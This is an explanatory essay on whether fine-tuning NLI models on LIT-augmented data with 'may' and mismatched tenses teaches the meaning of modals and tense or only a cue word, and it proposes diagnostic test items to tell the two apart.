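# Whether fine-tuning on augmented data teaches a language model a linguistic phenomenon or only cues

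## The task, the added data and the experiment that raised the question

Fine-tuning on augmented data is a way to correct a weakness in a language model. A developer finds that the model mishandles some feature of language, such as tense or the modal verb "may", generates a few thousand examples that show the feature, and trains the model further with those examples included. The model's score on new examples of the same kind then often rises to nearly 100%. The model may have learned what the feature contributes to the meaning of any sentence it occurs in, or it may have learned only which words go with which answer. In either case it can get full marks on a test made by the same procedure as the training examples, so a high score on that test does not show which of the two it has learned.

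The question came up in a sharp form in 2020, in an experiment on natural language inference (NLI).

### Natural language inference and fine-tuning

An NLI system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels for the pair. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, and contradiction that it is false whenever the premise is true. The remaining label, neutral, is for a hypothesis that the premise neither establishes nor rules out. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as premise and one hypothesis for each:

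- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About 2,500 crowd workers then wrote their own hypotheses for other captions, without seeing the photos. The resulting Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people each chose a label, and the majority label became the official one. Individual labels matched the official label 89% of the time.

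Some labels depend on a convention about whether the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. If they may describe different boats, the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by having both sentences describe one photographed scene. Editing a pair so that its sentences concern different times brings the uncertainty back.

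Photo captions contain little tense or modality, which was one reason to build a larger corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method to collect 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. In this corpus, called MultiNLI or MNLI, 28% of the development pairs contain a modal verb, against under 1% in SNLI. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so a model can be tested separately on familiar genres (the "matched" set) and unfamiliar ones (the "mismatched" set). Among the pairs with a modal verb, the most common label was entailment, at 35%. The three labels are nearly equal in frequency, so this is about the share one would expect if modals as a class gave no hint of the answer.

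NLI is no longer one of the standard tests. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that developers of large language models rarely report NLI scores. The best models they tested scored 80 to 90% on some of the datasets. They also checked by hand 40 of the largest model's MNLI answers that had been marked wrong, and every one left some room for interpretation. The task is still useful for controlled experiments, because an experimenter can change one word in a pair and work out whether the right answer should change.

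The 2020 experiment used two language models: BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. Both are first pretrained to fill in missing words across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further for a single task. For NLI, the developer feeds it labelled pairs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the correct label more probable, regardless of how the model arrived at it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) pointed out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that if a shortcut gives the right output often enough, training does little to make the model learn anything deeper.

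### Wording that gave the label away

By 2018, researchers had good reason to think that NLI systems had found such shortcuts. The better systems labelled over 85% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI, but it scored 67.0%. On MNLI's matched set it scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

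The clues lay in the workers' choice of words. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as expected by chance, and it grows as they occur together more often. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" turned out to be signs of contradiction, "outdoors" and "animal" signs of entailment, and "tall", "sad" and "because" signs of neutral. Such patterns arise easily when workers reuse an idea. A worker who needs a false sentence about a picture of people playing football can write that they are sleeping, and can do the same for the next picture, whatever it shows. The instructions probably contributed too, since their sample hypotheses contain "animals", "outdoors" and a clause of purpose ("to catch a stick"),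 all of which also appeared as clues in the workers' sentences.

To test whether models use the clues in the data, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), then ran three strong NLI systems on each group. The best system scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may reflect pairs that are difficult for other reasons, but 72.7% is still far below the overall score that had made the task look nearly solved.

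These clues are called annotation artefacts, and they can arise even when every example is correct. Replacing "dog" with "animal", for instance, is a valid way to write a hypothesis that follows from a premise about a dog. The problem is that the word and the label occur together too often across the dataset. Deleting the examples responsible does not reliably fix this. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new artefact.

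Later work has found the same thing with newer tools. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 61.6%. "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times, always in contradictions, while phrases of future intent such as "going to" pointed to neutral. Replacing the crowd workers with language models seems to make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the original SNLI instructions, and classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses scored between 86 and 96%. In the hypotheses written by one of the models, Mistral 7B, "may" occurred 3,815 times, 98% of them under the neutral label. Presumably a model told to write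 something that might be true often uses "may". Whatever the reason, the word can become a sign of neutral without anyone writing a rule that links the two.

A shortcut can also depend on both sentences. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This answer is right for many MNLI pairs but wrong for "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". They built HANS, a test set with thousands of pairs of both kinds. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on the MNLI test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it scored between 4 and 16%, depending on the type of pair. Guessing would have scored 50%.

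### Contrast sets

An ordinary test set cannot expose an artefact that it shares with the training set. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed making small edits to test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. In one of their examples, a sentence about two chow dogs is true of a pair of photographs, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. Nearly all the wording stays the same, so a model that relied on a clue in that wording will still give the old answer, which is now wrong.

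They formally define a contrast set around a test item *x* as a sample of items *x′* with correct labels *y′*. Each *x′* lies within a small distance ε of *x* and typically has a different label. This distance has no fixed measure for sentences, so they left it to expert judgement. Experts wrote contrast sets by hand for ten datasets, which took about a person-week per thousand items. Models were less accurate on these sets than on the original test sets, in some cases by as much as 25%.

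Gardner and colleagues warned that a contrast set has only negative predictive power. Failure shows that a model has the wrong rule near an item, but success on a handful of edits cannot show that it has the right one. They also doubted that a program could make label-changing edits, since in most cases it would already have to be able to do the task. They kept such items out of the training data because training on them could give a model "additional artificially simple decision boundaries", or new shortcuts.

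Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, instead automated the edits and trained on the results. They also widened the term "contrast set" to include edits that leave the label unchanged.

### How LIT edits a sentence

LIT relies on the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules that linguists had been writing by hand for more than twenty years. A program called ACE uses the grammar to turn a sentence into a representation of its structure and meaning, and to generate sentences from a representation of meaning.

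The parser first turns a sentence such as "Alice saw Bob" into a list of small statements: there is an event of seeing, it happened in the past, its first participant is named Alice and its second is named Bob. A transformation rule then edits this list. The rule for it-clefts, which put one participant up front for emphasis, adds a new element with two slots, fills one with Alice and the other with the seeing, and makes the new element the head of the whole. The grammar then generates every sentence it allows for the edited meaning, including "It is Alice who saw Bob". There are often several, so GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, ranks them by how probable their wording is, and LIT keeps the most probable one.

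Editing a sentence through its meaning avoids errors that editing the words directly would introduce. Putting "may" in front of the verb in "Alice is driving a car" yields "Alice may is driving a car", whereas the grammar produces "Alice may be driving a car". The grammar also does not generate strings such as "Alice may will see Bob", so a faulty combination of edits produces no sentence. The generated sentences are mostly grammatical. Three annotators checked 50 sentences for each type of edit, and a majority accepted all 50 of the sentences with "may" as grammatical.

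Li and colleagues wrote a rule for each type of edit to determine the edited pair's label, which the grammar does not supply. Their illustrations all start from the contradiction between the premise "Alice is driving a car" and the hypothesis "Alice is playing piano".

Two of the edits change the label. Adding "may" to the premise makes the pair neutral, because "Alice may be driving a car" leaves open whether she is playing the piano. The pair also becomes neutral when one sentence is in the future tense and the other is in the past, in either order. For example, "Alice will be driving a car" does not conflict with "Alice was playing piano". Entailments become neutral just as contradictions do, since "Two dogs may be running through a field" does not guarantee that there are animals outdoors.

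The other two preserve the label, and LIT applies each to both sentences. With it-clefts, the pair becomes "It is Alice who is driving a car" and "It is Alice who is playing piano". With passives, it becomes "A car is being driven by Alice" and "Piano is being played by Alice". Neither edit changes the facts described, so the sentences still contradict each other.

### Accuracy before and after augmentation

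Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each model. One saw the original training data, some 392,000 pairs in the case of MNLI. The other saw the same data plus the edited pairs: about 13,000 with "may", 13,000 with it-clefts, and 3,000 each with passives and with the two orders of mismatched tenses. That makes roughly 35,000 additions, or 9% of the original number. Training ran for three passes over the data in both cases. The test pairs came from MNLI's development set, edited in the same ways. RoBERTa-large, the strongest of the four models, gave these results on the matched genres:

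| Edit | Number of test pairs | Accuracy without added data | Accuracy with added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" in the premise | about 1,000 | 15.13% | 99.11% |
| Future premise, past hypothesis | 221 | 5.43% | 99.10% |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | 262 | 41.98% | 99.62% |
| It-cleft in both sentences | about 1,000 | 85.17% | 89.80% |
| Passive in both sentences | 236 | 90.99% | 91.85% |

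On the 221 pairs with a future premise and a past hypothesis, the number of right answers rose from 12 to 219. Accuracy on unedited MNLI pairs barely changed, going from 90.01% to 90.14% on the matched set and from 90.34% to 89.84% on the mismatched set.

The low scores in the first column of results are well below the 33% or so that guessing would give. Since the correct answer to all these pairs is neutral, the model must have been answering "entailment" or "contradiction" to nearly all of them, presumably the same answer that had been right before the edit. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of the reliance on overlapping words that McCoy and colleagues had described, since one extra "may" hardly changes the overlap. Their second explanation was that the training data contained few relevant examples. Among the MNLI sentences that LIT could analyse, only 0.58% contained "may", and no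 pairs had one sentence in the past and the other in the future. Although modal verbs in general are common in MNLI, "may" is rare, so a model had few chances to learn what it does.

The 41.98% for a past premise with a future hypothesis stands out, and the experiment does not explain it. The model may have benefited from an older artefact. In SNLI, mentions of the future in a hypothesis were already a mild sign of neutral, as Román Jaimes's "going to" example shows. If MNLI's writers also tended to mention the future in neutral hypotheses, "will" in the hypothesis would have pushed the model towards the right answer before it was trained on any edited pairs.

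### What the 99% measures

A model can get the scores in the last column without using most of the sentence. The rules for "may" and for mismatched tenses turn entailments and contradictions into neutral pairs and never produce any other label. A model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise contains "may" would therefore get every "may" pair in the test right. The training data made this shortcut easy to learn. If "may" is as rare in the rest of MNLI as in the part LIT could analyse, the training premises contained about 2,300 natural uses of it, with a variety of labels. The augmentation added 13,000 more, all labelled neutral.

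The results for the smaller models fit this reading. Without the added data, the four models differ by almost six points on ordinary MNLI pairs, from 84.31% for the smaller BERT to 90.01% for RoBERTa-large. With it, all four score between 99.11% and 99.41% on the "may" pairs, and RoBERTa-large scores lowest. The weakest model therefore learns to label these pairs as well as the strongest does. A one-word cue would explain this, but a very simple rule of meaning might too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

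The quality of the labels is a stronger reason for doubt. Li and colleagues had three experts judge 100 randomly chosen edited pairs. Agreement with the labels assigned by the rules was 79% overall, 92% for label-preserving edits and 76% for label-changing ones. A single annotator agrees with MNLI's official label 88.7% of the time. The rules have exceptions. A premise and hypothesis in different tenses can still conflict, as in Li and colleagues' own example, "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating". A sentence containing "may" can also still entail a hypothesis. "The man who owns the shop may be asleep" entails that a man owns the shop, since only his being asleep is uncertain.

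The model gave the rule's label to more than 99% of the test pairs, while experts, who know what the words mean, gave it to about 76% of a sample of 80. The sample figure could be off by about nine points in either direction, which is far too little to close the gap. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learned what "may" and tense mean. If many of the disagreements are cases like Alice's death, a model that understood tense well should have scored lower on them. The high score shows that the model reproduces the labelling rule, even where the rule is wrong. It doesn't show whether the model has linked one word to one label or learned something with more structure that happens to make the same mistakes.

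Coverage also limits the experiment. LIT transformed both sentences in 21.0% of MNLI's pairs and 19.7% of SNLI's. The grammar fails more often on complicated sentences, so the added pairs and the test pairs, which went through the same filter, tend to contain simple ones. The figures therefore don't measure how the fine-tuned model would treat "may" in a long, complicated premise.

### Modality and tense in later models

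Many models larger than BERT and RoBERTa still had the original weakness, at least in the studies that have looked. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, put 14,320 yes-or-no questions to 29 models, most of them with openly available weights. One type of question asks whether, if somebody is probably going to be at a party, it is true that they might be there. Hasan and colleagues computed each model's accuracy separately on the questions whose answer is yes and on those whose answer is no, and counted the lower figure, so a model that always gives the same answer gets zero. LIT's "may" pairs cannot be scored this way because they all have the same correct answer, so LIT's test would reward a model that always gives that answer. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance, and most leaned towards yes or towards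 no whatever the inference.

Perfect forms in Chinese and Japanese do not mark tense as English "had", "has" and "will have" do. In *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect*, Lu, Jin and Yanaka (2025) asked nine models whether, for instance, "Hanako has already quit her job" follows from a sentence saying that she will have quit by the time Taro graduates next year. It does not follow, but GPT-4 said that it did in every such pair in both languages. Claude 3.5, the best of the nine, was right in 87% of the Chinese pairs and 42% of the Japanese. The Chinese hypotheses repeat words of the premise exactly, and Lu and colleagues suspected that the models used the same overlap shortcut that had misled BERT. All nine models date from 2023 to early 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

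Neither study fine-tuned a model, so they give evidence about how common the weakness is but not about what a model learns from fine-tuning meant to remove it.

After reporting the jump in accuracy, Li and colleagues acknowledged that the models may "simply memorize the 'trick'" of associating "may" and mismatched tenses with the label neutral, and they left the question of whether the models rely on it to future work. They then tested RoBERTa on sentences that combined two edits it had seen only separately. Its accuracy stayed high on most of the combinations, and they concluded that it "has learned something systematic about the transformations in the augmented dataset".

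## Memorised examples, cue associations and systematic rules

RoBERTa may have gained either a memorised "trick" or "something systematic" from the added pairs, but Li and colleagues defined neither term. Defining both precisely shows which test items would tell them apart. A third possibility is that the model stored the training examples themselves.

### Three things a model may have learned

A model has memorised its training items if it labels the training pairs correctly but has learned nothing it can use on other pairs. Memorisation of this kind cannot explain LIT's results, because the test pairs were new to the model and it would have done no better on them than before the augmentation. The rise in accuracy must come from something that applies to unseen sentences. Li and colleagues wrote that the model may "memorize" a "trick", but the trick they had in mind would also apply to unseen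 sentences.

A cue association is a function of a single fact about the input, namely whether a certain word is there:

c("may" in the premise) = neutral

c(no "may" in the premise) = whatever the model would have answered anyway

Nothing else in the two sentences affects the first line. The model does not need to detect where "may" appears, what it applies to or what the hypothesis is about.

A systematic rule depends on more. It takes in the operator, which is the logician's term for a word such as "may", "must" or "not" that changes what a sentence commits its speaker to. It takes in the operator's position and scope, meaning which sentence the word is in and how much of that sentence it applies to. And it takes in R, the relation between the underlying sentences that remain when the operator is gone:

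r(operator, position and scope, R) = label

For "may" in the sense of possibility, the rule has these values among others:

- "May" applies to the whole premise and the hypothesis is a plain statement of fact: neutral, whatever R is.
- "May" applies only to a side remark in the premise: R, unchanged.
- "May" applies to the whole of both sentences: entailment if R is entailment, and neutral otherwise.

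LIT's "may" pairs are all meant to be of the first type, so c and r both score 100% against LIT's labels. More test pairs of this type would not distinguish c from r. A model that always answered "neutral" would also score 100% here, but RoBERTa cannot be doing that, because it stayed accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs. It must be detecting some difference between the edited pairs and ordinary ones, but that difference could be a single word.

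### What "may" means

The values of r come from the standard account of modal words, which uses the idea of a possible world, a complete way that things could be. As Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, explain it, "Alice may be eating" is true if she is eating in at least one possible world, and "Alice must be eating" is true if she is eating in all of them. Logicians write ◇p for "possibly p" and □p for "necessarily p", and each can replace the other with the help of negation:

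◇p = ¬□¬p

In words, something is possible exactly when it is not certain to be false.

In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) compare "might" and "must" with "some" and "every". "Some boy is sitting" is true if at least one boy is sitting, and "It might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one relevant possible world. Which worlds are relevant depends on the sense of the modal. In the epistemic sense, they are the worlds that fit what is known. When the modal expresses permission, they are the worlds where everyone follows the rules, so "You may eat a cookie" is true if you eat one in at least one of those worlds.

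Both senses of "may" are common. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) cites corpus counts in which 83% of the uses of "may" in mostly written American English are epistemic. The rest are "root" uses, a class that covers permission, obligation and ability. In recordings of British mothers playing with their two-year-olds, 56% of the uses were root. LIT mostly adds "may" to descriptions of scenes, and readers naturally take "Alice may be driving a car" to express a possibility.

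In its epistemic sense, "may" makes a sentence weaker, because whatever is actually the case is also possible (p entails ◇p). A weaker premise cannot entail or contradict anything that the stronger one did not. Adding "may" to a premise can therefore turn an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair, but it cannot turn a neutral pair into either.

This supports the core of LIT's labelling rule. It also means that a model that ignores "may" will correctly label every non-neutral item with an epistemic "may" in the premise, because removing the word doesn't change the label. RoBERTa seems to have ignored it before the augmentation. Correct answers on non-neutral items are therefore no better proof of understanding than correct answers on LIT's pairs, and the important question is whether one model can get both right.

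### Diagnostic items

An item is diagnostic if the cue association and the systematic rule give different answers. The cue association always gives "neutral" when the premise contains "may", so diagnostic items have "may" in the premise and a correct answer other than "neutral". The table starts with a pair of LIT's type for comparison, and the remaining rows are diagnostic.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Skipping "may" | Cue association | Systematic rule |
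|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice may be driving a car. | Alice is driving a car. | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| Alice may be driving a car. | Alice may be driving a vehicle. | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| Alice may be driving a car. | It is certain that Alice is not driving. | contradiction | neutral | contradiction |
| Alice, who may be ill, is driving. | Alice is driving. | entailment | neutral | entailment |
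| Alice, who may be ill, is driving. | Alice is not driving. | contradiction | neutral | contradiction |
| Alice may have stopped smoking. | Alice used to smoke. | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| Visitors may park here. | Visitors are allowed to park here. | neutral | neutral | entailment |

"Alice may be driving a car" entails "Alice may be driving a vehicle" because in every world where she drives a car, she drives a vehicle. *Blindness to Modality Helps Entailment Graph Mining* (2021) gives the general pattern: if buying something entails owning it, then possibly buying it entails possibly owning it. This item is a weak test on its own. A model could pass it with a slightly more elaborate cue, answering "neutral" only when "may" is in the premise and missing from the hypothesis, or by answering "entailment" whenever both sentences contain "may". The reversed pair catches the second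 shortcut, because "Alice may be driving a vehicle" does not establish that she may be driving a car, so the right answer is neutral.

The item with "certain" follows from the equivalence of ◇p and ¬□¬p. If it is certain that Alice is not driving, there is no possible world in which she is driving.

In the two items about Alice's illness, "may" applies only to her being ill. The premise states that she is driving, and a model has to work out the scope of "may" to recognise this. The item about smoking is harder because "stopped" presupposes that she once smoked, and that presupposition still holds under "may", much as it did with the man who owns the shop.

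The parking example is the only one in the table where both shortcuts fail. Permission does not weaken a sentence the way possibility does, since people park where they are not allowed to and leave permitted spaces empty. Skipping "may" leaves "Visitors park here", which can be true whether or not they are allowed to.

Sentences about the month of May offer another check. "Alice visited Rome in May" entails that she visited Rome. Li and colleagues used "uncased" versions of BERT, which convert all text to lower case, so the month and the verb "may" become the same word. A BERT model that had only learned to associate "may" with the neutral label would label this pair neutral. RoBERTa keeps capital letters, so it could distinguish the month from the verb.

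"May" can also appear in the hypothesis alone, a case that Li and colleagues left for future work. If Alice is driving a car, then "Alice may be driving a vehicle" follows, because what is true is possible. Some annotators might still hesitate, since people seldom say "may" about something they know. Other pairs of this type depend on whose knowledge "may" refers to. "Alice is driving a car" and "Alice may be playing piano" are a contradiction for someone who accepts the premise and so rules out the piano, but neutral if "may" refers to the knowledge of someone who hasn't heard the premise, who might still be right to say it. Pairs that are entailments without "may" are therefore the safest items to use. They are worth including because "may" in a hypothesis can also be a cue for the neutral label, as it was in the hypotheses that Mistral 7B wrote.

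A model can get a diagnostic item wrong for reasons other than relying on the cue. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on sentence pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments. The model got 93.6% of such pairs right when they came from MNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS. The HANS pairs contain passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so word overlap may not explain all of the errors on HANS.

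The remedy is to give each diagnostic item a control without the modal, such as "Alice, who is ill, is driving" paired with "Alice is driving". If the model gets the control right and the version with "may" wrong, "may" is the likely cause. If it gets both wrong, the relative clause is probably the cause. Running the same items on a copy of the model trained without the added data would strengthen the test. That copy should get most of them right for the wrong reason, so a sharp fall in accuracy after augmentation would suggest that the model had learned a new cue.

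A limited search found no study that fine-tuned a model on modal data and then tested it on modal items whose correct answer is not neutral. The experiment would be small, because LIT's code is public and a few dozen hand-written items of each type, with their controls, would be enough to show whether the model answers "neutral" to nearly all of them.

### When a correlation is spurious

Researchers disagree about whether a model that relies on a word such as "may" is doing anything wrong. The strictest view is that of Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input gives any information about the label:

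p(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y, for each feature xᵢ

They argue that language understanding should count as such a task, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. One of their examples is "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain the word are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic. In their view, the correlation reflects what people tend to write about films, and a model that uses it has learned nothing about how words combine into meanings.

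They also give a simple model of how these correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that there are two labels, equally common, and that a writer comes up with examples without any bias. Whenever a certain word turns up with the label that the writer does not associate with it, the writer discards the example with probability r. Among the examples with that word, the half with the favoured label all survive, and a share 1 − r of the other half does. The proportion with the favoured label is then

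p = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r is zero and approaches 1 as r does. Collecting more examples in the same way does not bring the figure down. It only makes the deviation easier to detect, as their test statistic shows:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of the label among n occurrences of the word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third for NLI.

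The test gives an extreme result for LIT's training data. MNLI's writers produced one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis for every premise, so about a third of the original pairs with "may" in the premise should be neutral. If "may" is as rare throughout MNLI as in the part that LIT could analyse, the added pairs raise that share to around 90% and give a z of about 150. When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to the 28,000 different words in SNLI, a word needed a z of only about 5 to count as an artefact. In their model, adapted to three labels, the same imbalance would arise if a writer discarded 94% of the entailments and contradictions with "may" in the premise.

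Much weaker correlations are enough to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs and compared high-z words with low-z words. In a model trained on SNLI, the high-z words raised the average probability of the label they were correlated with by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. These words included ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near".

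It is hard to treat all such correlations as faults. If an epistemic "may" is added to the main clause of randomly chosen premises in a balanced set of NLI pairs, the share of neutral pairs among those changed has to rise, because "may" turns other labels into neutral but never turns neutral into another label. This correlation comes from the word's meaning, not from a biased writer. Removing it would require adding enough sentences like "Alice, who may be ill, is driving" to restore the balance.

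Joshi and colleagues drew a distinction that fits this case better, using two ideas from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else took the feature's place. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to examples that have neither, and is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label. With Y(X = x) for the label an example would have if feature X were set to x, the definitions are:

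PN = p( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = p( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Both are averages over the contexts in which the feature can occur. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

The name of a director in a film review has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), because swapping "Spielberg" for another name does not change the verdict. A model should ignore it. Negation in NLI has high PN and low PS, because removing "not" from a contradiction usually destroys the contradiction, but adding "not" to a sentence does not reliably create one. A model has to use the word, as a human reader does, and this is a fault only when the model ignores the other things that the answer depends on.

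"May" is a word of this kind. Its PN for the label neutral is high in LIT's pairs, because removing it restores the original entailment or contradiction. Its PS depends on which contexts are averaged. In LIT's edits, adding "may" to an entailment or a contradiction always produces the label neutral, so PS is 1 and the word is not spurious. PS is lower across English as a whole, because "may" can appear in a side remark or express permission, or the hypothesis can contain its own modal. The model was trained mostly on contexts like LIT's, where treating "may" as sufficient was correct, so nothing in the added data could have taught it otherwise.

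This also limits methods that use the two probabilities to find good features. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) proposes estimating the necessity and sufficiency of each feature in a classifier's last layer and giving more weight to features that score high on both. If the estimates came from LIT's "may" pairs, the presence of "may" would presumably score very high on both.

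*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), a reply to *Competency Problems*, showed that a feature can correlate with a label without affecting it, or affect the label without correlating with it. Eisenstein used a toy grammar that generates sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" correlates with positive sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change any review's sentiment. Conversely, if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, negation has no correlation with sentiment, although removing it from a review reverses its sentiment.

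MNLI before the augmentation is close to the second situation. "May" in a premise gave almost no information about the label, as Gardner and colleagues require, but the model trained on it got most of LIT's "may" pairs wrong. So a model can train on data in which a word isn't correlated with the label and still not learn what the word does.

Joshi and colleagues found similar evidence. They grouped MNLI pairs by word overlap between the two sentences and balanced the labels within each group, so that overlap no longer predicted the label. RoBERTa-large trained only on high-overlap pairs still did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. When the pairs were instead grouped by an irrelevant feature, whether the hypothesis ended in two exclamation marks, the choice of training group made little difference. Joshi and colleagues suggest that entailments with high and low overlap require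 different knowledge, such as synonyms in one case and facts about the world in the other, which balancing the labels does not supply.

Eisenstein concluded that spuriousness cannot be usefully defined without knowledge of the subject matter. For "may", that knowledge is the semantics set out above. The test from *Competency Problems* is a good warning that a dataset would reward a cue, but it is a poor description of what the model should do, since an ideal reader's answers would also correlate with "may". The account in terms of necessity and sufficiency correctly identifies the fault as relying on "may" alone.

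### Heuristics and degrees of systematicity

One could object that this holds models to a standard that people do not meet. The standard goes back to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people use heuristics and depart from strict rules. It also cites evidence that knowledge of the world interferes with how both people and language models judge logical validity. Neural networks trained to handle new combinations sometimes match human answers, including the errors, better than purely rule-based models do.

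Wang and Shi tested adults fluent in English on short logical arguments, some of which contained modals. Of 710 answers, 59.5% were correct, where guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 64.0% on arguments about what is possible and 56.6% on arguments about what is certain, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were right only 22.5% of the time on the fallacy of inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q".

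Griffiths and colleagues accept that a gap remains, though they consider it smaller than ever. Small changes to an input can still alter a network's behaviour unexpectedly. For example, a misspelling or a change of capitalisation can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. They call for tasks that better diagnose whether a system follows rules.

The objection has a more specific answer in the case of "may". A cue can differ from a rule even if nobody follows the rule perfectly. People who fail at abstract syllogisms would presumably still understand from "Alice, who may be ill, is driving" that only her illness is uncertain. Whatever heuristics they use take account of the scope of "may" in a simple sentence, which a one-word cue does not do.

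The objection is right that a model can rely on a cue to different degrees, and diagnostic items can measure how much. If accuracy is the same on the items with "may" as on their controls, the model shows no sign of using the cue. If accuracy drops to zero, the model relies only on the cue. If it drops partway, "may" could be making the model more likely to predict neutral, with clear evidence in the rest of the pair sometimes overriding it. The model could also be handling some constructions and not others, so each type of item needs its own score.

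### Modals in models without special training

What a model can learn from augmented data depends partly on what it already knows about modals. Holliday and colleagues ran the first broad test of this knowledge in 2024. They asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from premises with "if", "might" and "must", using 20 versions of each inference and 20 more with invented words, so that knowledge of the world could not help. When the models had to answer immediately, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5% on the inferences whose validity is not in dispute, and several small models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Reasoning step by step helped many models, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 74.0% to 89.8%.

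The models' errors are more informative than their total scores. Nearly all the models accepted that if some keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places at once. Many were also inconsistent. They accepted an argument of the form "If Mary came, Sue must have come; it is not the case that Sue must have come; so Mary did not come." But they rejected the same argument with "Sue might not have come" as its second step, although they accepted elsewhere that "might not" and "not must" are equivalent.

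Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralised from a simpler pattern, "if p then q; not q; so not p", which is valid for sentences without modals. The version with "not must" looks like that pattern, unlike the version with "might not". If so, the models were responding more to the form of the argument than to what the modals mean. This pattern is subtler than a one-word cue, but relying on it can lead to wrong answers for much the same reason.

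In a 2025 study, Wang and Shi built 24,000 questions from 24 logical forms, with each argument stated either plainly, as a possibility, or as a necessity. All ten openly available models did better on possibility than on necessity. Llama 3 70B, for instance, scored 84% on possibility and 55% on necessity. In a sample of 2,000 questions, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, got every possibility question right but only 77% of the necessity questions. The open models did worse on necessity partly because they tended to answer "no" to those questions regardless of the argument.

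The low scores that Hasan and colleagues reported in 2026 do not contradict this, because the team switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

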